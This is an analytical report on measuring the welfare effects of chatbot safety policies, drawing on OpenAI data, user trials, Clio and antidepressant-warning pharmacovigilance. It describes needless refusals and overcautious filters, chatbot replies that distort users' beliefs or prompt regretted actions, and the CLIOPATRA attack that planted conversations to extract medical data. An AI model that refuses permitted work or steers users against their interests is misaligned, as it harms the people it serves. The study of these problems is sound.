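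If this person's messages fall from 40 a week to 5, they may have seen a doctor and started sleeping, grown tired of hearing about doctors, or moved to another chatbot. Engagement is the same in all three cases. A rise to 80 would be just as ambiguous, since people may write more because the chatbot helps or because they are getting worse.

High user ratings can also mislead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to search more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or lead the user to act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written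 and then regretting it. Users apparently gave a conversation a poor rating only if they noticed the harm.

The researchers couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the result doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers. But a policy that stops a chatbot from confirming someone's persecution fantasy could work well and still lower the chatbot's ratings.

Even advice that people follow may not help them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Sharma and colleagues say the study found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

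### What OpenAI reported in October 2025

A company can publish a lot about response quality without measuring users' welfare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI first estimated how many people the update might concern. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly, partly because a system that finds such rare conversations will also flag some harmless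 ones.

The estimates describe what people write and are not diagnoses. Attachment is especially hard to interpret. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the research doesn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

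OpenAI then reported how much less often the updated model gave "undesired" responses, meaning ones that didn't fully comply with its guidelines.

| Topic | Reduction in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Responses the clinicians rated | Score on automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 677 | 27% to 92% |
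| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 630 | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 507 | 50% to 97% |

The improvement is probably real, since three kinds of measurement all show it. Its size is less clear, because the live figures and the clinicians' figures use different older models for comparison, and both the clinicians and the automated tests assessed deliberately difficult conversations.

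The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often, reaching the same verdict on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. The agreement expected by chance depends on the share of responses they found desirable, which OpenAI didn't report. If they found half desirable, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

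All these figures are ratings of responses. OpenAI did not report whether anyone called a helpline, slept better or came to less harm. It also did not report needless interventions, such as treating ordinary sadness, a religious belief or a scene in a novel as an emergency. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document for the update, does not provide this information either. Its mental health tests use AI graders to check only whether a reply contains anything OpenAI's policy forbids, so a model could score very well even if it answered every gloomy remark with a crisis number.

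Only one test in the addendum, a set of short factual questions, could reveal a side effect. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and the test does not measure how the model treats people who are merely sad.

The tests also change. The August model scored 51% on emotional reliance in the October addendum, but 69% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later. As with Anthropic's system cards, readers therefore can't directly compare scores from different documents.

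The GPT-5.1 document also shows that two measures of response quality can disagree. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on the offline mental health test, down from 94% for the October model, but early measurements during A/B tests suggested a slight improvement in live use. OpenAI had little confidence in the live result because undesired responses are rare. The offline test also uses long, difficult conversations, so both results could be right. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate extended mental health conversations. These should catch failures that build up over many messages, but because the users are simulated, the tests can't measure whether real people end up better or worse off.

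### Trials of chatbot use and wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have tried to measure how ChatGPT affects its users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), AI classifiers searched over 3 million conversations, which no one read, for signs of emotional use. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. But the researchers couldn't tell whether some users became more emotional over time because of ChatGPT's behaviour or because of events in their lives.

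They therefore also ran a four-week randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 people who completed it had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

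By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial than people who used it less. The researchers adjusted for people's starting levels but didn't randomly assign how long they used ChatGPT, so some people may have used it more because their month was going badly.

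Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either of two voices were less lonely than those using text. But voice also led people to talk for longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out any harm that voice causes by increasing usage. A company testing a safety policy could miss harm in the same way if it adjusted for message counts that the policy had changed. It should first compare everyone assigned to each version, whatever they did afterwards.

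*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a change closer to a safety policy. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

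Satisfaction, engagement and welfare did not move together. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health. The 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations rules out all but very small average effects, but it does not rule out serious harm to a few people.

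A company that makes its chatbot less warm to discourage dependence should expect a one-week test to exaggerate how much users will mind. But the company can also make the chatbot too cold. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions.

The length of a trial affects its results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but the difference had gone by day 21, so a two-week trial would not have shown that it was temporary.

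Welfare also has several parts, and one may improve while others don't. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week break from AI reduced loneliness and led people to meet others more often, but didn't detectably change their emotional state or broader wellbeing. A single wellbeing score could have hidden the improvement. The trial also suggests that lower engagement isn't necessarily bad for users, even when they mostly use AI for work.

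People who choose a chatbot may respond differently from people assigned to one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support did better than human support only when people had chosen it, but that using it shifted their later preferences whether or not they had. This limits what a company can learn from the other trials about people who seek out a chatbot in distress. None of these trials randomised a refusal rule or a crisis message, so they are better evidence about how to measure welfare than about how safety policies affect it.

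### Surveys, panels, linked records and clinicians

A short survey inside the product is cheap and quick, but it misses everyone who has stopped using the product. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey about ChatGPT, and the respondents were self-selected. The survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature they studied had launched first on phones.

Even with random assignment, survey results can mislead, because a policy can change who answers. Suppose two crisis messages each leave 20% of 10,000 users worse off. Under the old message, 30% of users answer the survey, whether or not they are worse off, and it correctly shows 20%. Under the new message, many of the users who are worse off stop opening the app, so only 10% of them answer, while everyone else still answers at 30%. The survey then has 200 replies from people who are worse off and 2,400 from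 everyone else, so the share worse off appears to have fallen to about 8%.

In a follow-up panel, researchers contact the same people days or months later, including those who no longer use the product. They can use established questionnaires on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. Some participants still drop out. Of the 2,539 people who joined the OpenAI and MIT trial, 61% didn't finish. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks dropped out, compared with 26% of the group that gave it up for one day.

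A company can calculate how much damage the missing people could do. If a share *r* of the panel replies, and a share *w* of those who reply are worse off, the true share lies between

*rw* and *rw* + (1 − *r*).

If 80% of a panel replies and 10% of those who reply are worse off, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, because any number of those who didn't reply could also be worse off. A larger panel with the same reply rate doesn't narrow this range, so replies from 90% of 2,000 people are usually more informative than replies from 10% of 100,000.

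People also misreport what they do. Two weeks after the AI break ended, participants who had taken the long break reported much less AI use than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, so the records may have missed a real difference, but some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

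Linking a user's account to outside records, with consent, avoids relying on the user's memory. For a crisis policy, these might cover prescriptions or emergency visits, and for a malware filter, they might show whether an engineer's security fix went live. But people who consent may differ from those who don't, and health records omit anyone who never seeks care. If a policy persuades more people to see a doctor, recorded diagnoses will rise even though those people may be better off. Serious outcomes are also too rare to detect in a panel of ordinary size.

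Lawsuits reveal some serious outcomes in detail and can show how a conversation went wrong. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. However, people who sue are not representative of users, and someone harmed by a needless refusal is much less likely to sue.

Clinicians can spot dangers that users miss, such as a chatbot agreeing with a delusion. But when they review only transcripts, they are predicting how the person fared. They may also share a professional preference for caution, as the professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed seemed to. It would be better for clinicians to interview consenting users a few weeks later, without knowing which policy each person had received.

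A company testing two crisis messages should follow up with everyone who receives either one and ask whether they contacted anybody, whether they held anything back from the chatbot, and how they are now. It also needs someone ready to respond if a reply reveals immediate danger.

### The cost to privacy

Much of this evidence comes from conversations that people consider intimate. Some may stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that the company analyses those conversations. They would then lose whatever help it gave them, and the company's data would understate users' distress. None of the trials measured how strongly monitoring deters people. Participants in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues felt fairly comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 on a 100-point scale, but they had agreed to take part in research.

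How a company acts on a disclosure probably matters as much as who can read it. In 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers see conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may report an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. By February 2026 parents could receive safety notifications about their teenagers, and OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact it could alert. Such alerts may save lives, but they also give some people a reason not to disclose their problems. A company should therefore keep welfare research separate from enforcement, and tell users plainly when an answer could lead it to contact someone.

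Researchers can also pay people for conversations they choose to share. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had sold through a data company, which removed direct identifiers before researchers saw the histories. Buying conversations this way makes consent much clearer, but people with the most intimate conversations are presumably the least willing to sell them.

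### Analysing conversations in aggregate

Companies can also study patterns across many conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic built for this. It works in four main steps:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
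3. A second model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see only the remaining groups. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find side effects nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to compare its safety classifiers' flags with a separate rating of how worrying each group of conversations was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A company could run the same comparison before and after a policy change, and have the model that reads each conversation record whether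 users said a refusal had left them stuck.

Clio is much less suited to measuring welfare. It analyses only conversations, so it can't show what people did next. It discards small groups to protect privacy, but this also removes evidence of rare harms, which may be the most serious. Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Privacy restrictions limited them to examining each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone had acted on Claude's advice or later regretted it.

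The privacy protection can also fail, because it depends on models following instructions rather than on a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations. Fewer were vulnerable when the dataset was larger. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described further protections it was exploring. The attack would probably be harder against the real system, but a company shouldn't promise users that aggregate results can never expose them.

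Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in a spring 2026 pilot it let three outside research institutions run their own studies with it. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's website and app, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. Anthropic reviewed every group by hand before sharing the results. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the testers in an outside privacy audit couldn't identify any user, but the audit didn't consider that an outside researcher might plant conversations. The pilot's data left out business accounts, as did the past ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues used.

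Users may not realise that Anthropic uses its analysis tool, Clio, in two ways. Anthropic's help page tells them that the analysis never concerns a specific individual, but that describes only general research. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. A company that studies user welfare should use the general research method and say so.

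Anthropic needs users' explicit agreement to follow them individually over time. It already interviews some users inside Claude. It says it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the answers of people who take part more than once. These interviews could become the kind of panel that Clio can't replace if Anthropic followed up regularly and included people who have stopped using Claude.

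## What drug safety monitoring offers and where the analogy fails

Drug regulators have long dealt with two problems that an AI company faces after a safety policy goes live. They must learn about harm from whoever happens to report it, and find out whether their own warnings and restrictions hurt patients. Both tasks are part of *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines after approval to detect, assess and prevent harm. The second task is the closer parallel, because a rule that stops a chatbot from giving medicine doses is more like a drug warning than a drug.

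### How regulators screen reports

A patient, doctor or manufacturer files a report when they suspect that a medicine has harmed someone. The report typically names the medicine and describes the patient, what happened and when. Staff then code phrases such as "didn't sleep a wink" as standard terms such as "insomnia", so that software can count similar reports together. They also merge duplicates, since a patient and a doctor may both report the same event.

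Regulators can't work out from these reports how common a reaction is, because they don't know how many people took the medicine without trouble or how many had the reaction and told nobody. So they compare reports across medicines. The *proportional reporting ratio* divides the share of one medicine's reports that mention a reaction by the same share for all other medicines.

A company can do the same with topics. Suppose it introduces the rule on medicine doses and receives 10,000 support tickets the next month (an invented figure).

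| | Complains about a refusal | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets about medicines | *a* = 40 | *b* = 160 | 200 |
| Tickets about other topics | *c* = 490 | *d* = 9,310 | 9,800 |

The ratio is

[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (40 / 200) / (490 / 9,800) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

Under a common rule, a combination deserves attention if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and it exceeds 4 by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is about 88, so the medicine tickets easily qualify.

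The threshold for a flag is deliberately low. If only ten tickets had mentioned medicines and three of them had complained about refusals, the ratio would be 6 and chi-squared about 13, so three complaints would be enough to raise a flag. A company that screens hundreds of topics will also get some flags by chance, so it should read the tickets before treating a flag as a finding.

When a drug is flagged, experts check whether the symptom began after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and returned if the patient started again. An AI company can run a much cleaner version of this check by sending the same request 20 times under the old policy and 20 times under the new one. If the model refuses 15 times under the new policy and never under the old one, the new policy caused the refusals, although the company still has to find out whether they hurt anyone.

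### How reports mislead

The 40 complaints could come from 400 refusals or from 40,000. Regulators often have only rough estimates of how many people use a drug, but a company can count its model's refusals. If the model refused 8,000 medicine questions that month, one refusal in 200 led to a complaint. The company still doesn't know how many of the other 7,960 refusals were mistakes.

The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with refusals. If the company fixes a bug that had caused 100 of the other medicine complaints, *b* falls from 160 to 60 and the ratio doubles to 8, even though refusal complaints haven't increased. And because the ratio compares topics with each other, the company can miss a rule that causes trouble on every topic. If a filter raised refusal complaints to a fifth of the tickets on every topic, the ratio for medicines would be 1. The company should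 also compare its complaints with those from before the launch.

Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator. Under-reporting is harder to handle when some people are much more likely to complain than others. Suppose an AI safety policy wrongly refuses 1,000 engineers, of whom one in 20 complains, and 5,000 people in distress, of whom one in 500 does. The company receives 50 complaints from engineers and 10 from people in distress, and may conclude that the policy mainly affects engineers. Users who can't tell that they were blocked won't complain about it.

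Publicity has the opposite effect. If a popular post about blocked medicine questions makes affected users four times as likely to write in, *a* rises from 40 to 160 and the ratio from 4 to 10, with no change in the number of refusals. Something like this may have happened with SSRI antidepressants. According to *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults*, reports linking them to suicidal thoughts or behaviour increased in the US and the UK before regulators issued warnings in 2004 and 2005. The increase may have been an early sign of real harm, but more young people were also taking the drugs, and public worry may have prompted more reports. The regulators based their warnings on randomised trials.

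### Feedback buttons, appeals, support tickets and app ratings

An AI company's channels for complaints differ in who uses them and how much they reveal.

| Channel | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The company sees the exact exchange and knows how many answers carried the button | People rate whether they liked the answer, which may not be whether it helped |
| Appeal | A reviewer decides whether the block was wrong | Only people who know about the block and have time to contest it will appeal |
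| Support ticket | Users can explain what a refusal cost them | Writing one takes effort, so mild or embarrassing problems go missing |
| App rating | Outsiders can see it | It usually can't be matched to a conversation, and a campaign can flood it |

The company needs one set of codes for all four kinds of report so that it can screen them together. Each report should record the topic, what the system did (refused, answered vaguely or switched models), what happened to the user as a result, and the versions of the model and policy. Staff should also merge duplicates, because one customer can press the button, appeal, write a ticket and leave a low rating about the same incident.

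Appeals cover only a few cases, although someone has checked each one. If a filter blocks 10,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win, the company can't conclude that 60% of the blocks were wrong. The true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, because nobody has checked the other 9,900 blocks. To narrow that range, the company has to review a random sample of the uncontested blocks.

Some users won't report problems to the company that caused them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts the state's governor had convened, recommended a public system for reporting adverse events, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. A shared database would also allow one company's reports to be compared with everyone else's, as drug regulators do with medicines. But the proposal mainly concerns harm from what AI systems do. A nurse who couldn't get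 dosage information from an AI system would have a reason to report it only if the form covered needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

### When the safety measure does the harm

A *risk minimisation measure* is a step to reduce a medicine's harms, such as a warning or a restriction on who may receive it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) explains how manufacturers and regulators should check whether these measures work. It notes that a measure can have unintended consequences, some of which may cancel out its benefits, and lists five ways this can happen. Each has a plausible counterpart in a chatbot.

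| Unintended outcome with a medicine | Possible counterpart with an AI safety policy |
|---|---|
| Patients switch to a treatment that is less safe for them | Users switch to a less careful chatbot |
| Patients outside the target group lose a medicine that was good for them | Nurses meet refusals under a rule meant for people at risk |
| Patients go untreated although an alternative exists | Users give up, although a pharmacist could have answered |
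| Patients don't keep to their treatment | Users keep the product but ignore its safety advice |
| Patients stay on the medicine and take another one to manage its effects | Users keep asking, with the help of a workaround |

The guideline recommends checking, in order, whether a measure reached the intended people, whether they understood it, what they then did, and how their health changed. For the medicine-dose rule, the company would check whether the new message appeared in every language and app, whether carers understood that the chatbot had left the figure out, whether they asked a pharmacist, and whether they ended up with the right dose. Checking in this order helps to explain a bad result. For example, if carers are badly informed because the phone app cut off the line about pharmacists, the company should fix the app before it rewrites the rule.

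The European Medicines Agency also wants manufacturers to choose their measures of success in advance. If a measure misses its threshold, the agency's guideline suggests finding out why, for instance through interviews. It warns that other events, such as new clinical guidelines, a pandemic or media attention, may influence the results.

The drug safety timetable doesn't transfer to AI. The guideline suggests a first evaluation within, for example, 12 to 24 months, to give healthcare time to adjust, and an overall evaluation within four years. *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2020) presented an earlier plan with dates at 12 to 18 months, three years and five years. Companies may replace a chatbot's model several times in four years, so it makes sense to keep the early and late evaluations but hold the first weeks after launch and the second months after.

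The guideline is also less strict about unintended effects than about intended ones. It says studying unintended effects may be appropriate when a regulator asks. *Unintended consequences of regulatory interventions*, a presentation on the European system, reports that only a minority of studies evaluate unintended effects. An AI company that checked for side effects after every major policy change would therefore do more than drug manufacturers usually do.

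### The American antidepressant warning

The longest-running dispute over the side effects of a drug warning concerns antidepressants. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began warning that these drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It reviewed trials in which young people on antidepressants were about twice as likely to have such thoughts or behaviour as those on a placebo, though nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

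The FDA wanted its warning about antidepressants and suicide risk to make doctors watch young patients more closely, but critics feared that patients would go without treatment. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (Fornaro, Anastasia et al., 2019) describes two Italian patients who refused antidepressants after reading about the risk, took only a tranquilliser, and later attempted suicide. Both recovered after they agreed to take an antidepressant. These cases show how a warning could do harm, but not how often it does, and nobody can know what would have happened to them without the warning.

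Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, looked for the effect in the records of 11 American health plans. They used an interrupted time series to compare the period before the warnings (2000 to late 2003) with the period after (2005 to 2010). They left out the five quarters in between, when the FDA was issuing the warnings. They had no reliable record of suicide attempts, so they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, a group that includes tranquillisers. The table shows the estimated effects in the second year after the warnings.

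| Age group | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic drug poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% (0.70 percentage points) | +21.7% (2 more per 100,000) |
| 18–29 | −24.3% (1.22 points) | +33.7% (4 more per 100,000) |
| 30–64 | −14.5% (1.62 points) | +5.2% (0.5 more per 100,000, possibly chance) |

This came to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The study found no change in deaths by suicide, but it could have detected only a very large increase, because at the rates it reports, the 1.1 million adolescents had only about three to nine such deaths a quarter.

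The adults make the results harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues used them as a comparison group because the warnings weren't aimed at them, but their antidepressant use also fell, and it fell the most in percentage points. If losing treatment leads to poisonings, we would expect poisonings among adults to rise too, but they didn't clearly do so. The researchers explain this by saying that adults turned to other treatments and young people didn't.

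### The argument about poisonings

The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) describes seven critical letters the journal published about the study. The main criticism was that the study used poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Mark Olfson, who co-wrote one of the letters, told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that most attempts by young people don't involve these drugs and that most poisonings with them aren't attempts. He suggested that drug misuse might explain the rise, since accidental stimulant poisonings had recently increased a lot.

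*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) makes the fullest case against the study. It points out that Lu and colleagues justified the proxy with Canadian figures, in which 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. The same validation study had put the American share at 67.2%. Two researchers from that study joined the critics and said that the proxy also missed about 60% of attempts.

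The researchers replied in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche* (Lu, Simon and Soumerai, 2014). In three of their own health systems, they had found that the proxy caught roughly 30% to 60% of attempts. Between 62% and 80% of adolescents' poisonings were deliberate overdoses, though the share was as low as 35% in some other groups. They conceded that the proxy couldn't show how common attempts were, but argued that missing many of them wouldn't bias a comparison over time. They had also chosen their methods in advance, and said the data showed a break at the time of the warnings, not a gradual trend.

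The reply is right that a proxy can miss most cases and still track changes, but only if the share it misses and the number of false cases both stay steady. If 67.2% of poisonings are attempts, a rise of about two thirds in the other 32.8% would produce the whole 21.7% increase among adolescents with no extra attempts. Among young adults, poisonings that aren't attempts would have to double. Those are large changes, but the estimates compare late 2006 with a trend that ended in 2003, which leaves three years for drug misuse to grow. The analysis also omits five quarters, so it can't show exactly when the break occurred.

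Some of the criticisms are weaker. Spielmans and colleagues say that antidepressant use changed by less than a percentage point. That is true only of the adolescents, and so few of them took antidepressants that the change still amounted to nearly a third of their use. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions could lead to more poisonings. But the poisonings mostly involved tranquillisers, and both Italian patients took a tranquilliser instead of the antidepressant they feared.

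### Who lost treatment?

The critics also objected to the study's use of *ecological* inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole populations. Prescriptions fell and poisonings rose, but the study didn't show that the people who went without antidepressants were the ones who were poisoned.

Spielmans and colleagues cite a national survey that comes closer to answering this. The share of young Americans on antidepressants dipped from about 2.25% to 1.75% after the warning and recovered by 2009. The dip occurred only among those whose parents didn't rate them as severely impaired. A second study, using insurance claims, found that antidepressant use fell from 42% to 35% among young people with newly diagnosed depression, but the fall among those with major depression was not statistically significant. Psychotherapy rose slightly, which contradicts the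 claim that young people found no substitute. These findings suggest that doctors mostly withheld the drugs from patients who needed them less. Some severely ill patients may still have lost treatment, because impairment isn't the same as suicide risk and a fall can be real without being statistically significant.

Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the matter:

- In the UK, prescriptions for young people fell by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005, but the downward trend in youth suicide didn't change, according to a study that Spielmans and colleagues describe. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that fewer prescriptions quickly cause more deaths.
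- In Japan, a label change in 2007 targeted people under 25. Ogino and Schmidt (2020), in *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, found that average prescribing fell only among men aged 25 and over. That looks like a side effect on the wrong group. But the insurance database grew more than fivefold during the study and the average age of its young members rose from about 13 to 17, which could have hidden a fall among them.
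- In Australia, antidepressant use among young people rose by about 66% between 2008 and 2018, while their suicide rate rose by about 49%, according to Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*. This points the other way, but it has the same weakness, since a growing number of distressed young people could explain both increases.

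The length of a study can also affect its result. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that SSRI use in the Netherlands and the UK changed temporarily during periods of heavy coverage but doubled over the decade, whereas a study that stopped after two years would have reported a fall.

A later review supports the critics of the warning. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), led by Stephen Soumerai, found 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs were least open to bias. Only one of these measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. The Hospitalist reports that visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50% across the studies, and that poisonings and suicides rose abruptly. Soumerai and colleagues want the FDA to replace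 the boxed warning with a routine one.

The review is good evidence that care declined, but weaker evidence about suicidal behaviour because it still relies partly on poisonings. It also isn't an independent check, since Soumerai worked on the 2014 study too. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, objects that other researchers had already rebutted important studies in the review.

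In spring 2026, Khan and colleagues argued in the Cato Institute's magazine that the boxed warning on antidepressants appears to have increased youth suicide. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026) rejected this in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*. The warning and its publicity probably reduced antidepressant use, including among people it wasn't meant for. It is still unclear whether the warning led to more suicide attempts or deaths.

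### What the dispute teaches about proxies

An AI company will often need proxies too, because it can't see overdoses or suicide attempts in its logs. It might count conversations in which users mention self-harm, but the policy itself could lead users to mention it less. That would be a worse problem than the one with the poisoning data, because the FDA's warning probably didn't change how hospitals recorded poisonings.

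The company should therefore check the proxy against what its own users report. For example, before and after the launch, it could ask a panel of consenting users whether they had thought about self-harm that week and, if so, whether they had told the chatbot. If the share who told it drops from 40% to 30%, mentions will fall by a quarter even if just as many users are having these thoughts.

It should also publish absolute and relative changes together. A 31% fall in antidepressant use and a fall of 0.70 percentage points are the same result, and each side of the dispute emphasised the figure that suited its argument. And it should try to find out who was affected. A 10% fall in answered medicine questions could be harmless if the people asking were idly curious, but serious if they were carers.

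### Where the analogy fails

A tablet contains the same substance from year to year, so regulators can pool years of reports about it. An AI policy may change every week, as may the model that applies it. Forty complaints from two months could concern eight versions of a filter, about five for each. Recording the version with each complaint helps the company keep the versions separate, but a version may be replaced before enough people have complained about it to reveal a rare harm.

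It is also harder to determine who has been exposed to an AI policy than to a drug. Drug researchers can count dispensed prescriptions, although people don't always take what they collect. Every user is exposed to a filter in one sense, but only a few ever trigger it. Researchers can identify those few from logs, but some other users avoid a subject because they expect a refusal, and the logs don't show who they are.

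A drug warning also leaves room for a doctor's judgement. If doctors cut back on antidepressants mainly for less impaired patients, as Spielmans and colleagues believe, they reduced the warning's side effects by deciding who still needed the drug. When a chatbot withholds dosage information, no doctor makes that judgement. The policy is more like a pharmacy refusing to sell the medicine to anyone who seems upset. A company that wants something closer to a warning could let the chatbot give the information with a caution, or ask a question first, wherever the danger is low enough.

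Independence may be the most important difference. The FDA doesn't sell the antidepressants it regulates, university researchers could study its warning in health-plan records, and their critics could check the claims against other data. An AI company writes the policy, holds the logs and decides whether the policy has worked, so outsiders can't write informed critiques of its analysis. Drug regulation isn't fully open either. Khan recounts asking Stone in 2005 and 2006 for the data behind an analysis of antidepressant risks, and was still arguing in 2026 that outsiders needed such data. But outsiders can at least debate the figures on drug safety, which they can't yet do for most AI companies.

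An AI company has an advantage over a drug regulator because it can often randomise, where the ethics allow it. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues point out in *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”* that nobody can issue a national drug warning to a random sample of the population, so the researchers had to rely on trends. Randomising would prevent a trend such as growing drug misuse from confusing the comparison. It would also prevent news coverage from doing so, unless the coverage changed how people reacted to the policy itself.

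The company can also reverse a mistake much faster than a drug regulator can. In January 2026 the FDA asked the makers of three obesity drugs to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts, according to epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026). The FDA first reviewed 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims, which found no increased risk. Those trials could show whether the drugs caused harm, but not whether the warnings had deterred people who would have benefited. A company can restore an old filter within hours. If it assigned the new filter at random, it can also estimate how many people that filter deterred.

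## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or reverse a policy

A company that can restore an old filter within hours still has to decide whether it should. The decision is hardest when the policy guards against a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, but takes a few minutes from each of a very large number of people.

### Weighing a rare catastrophe against many small harms

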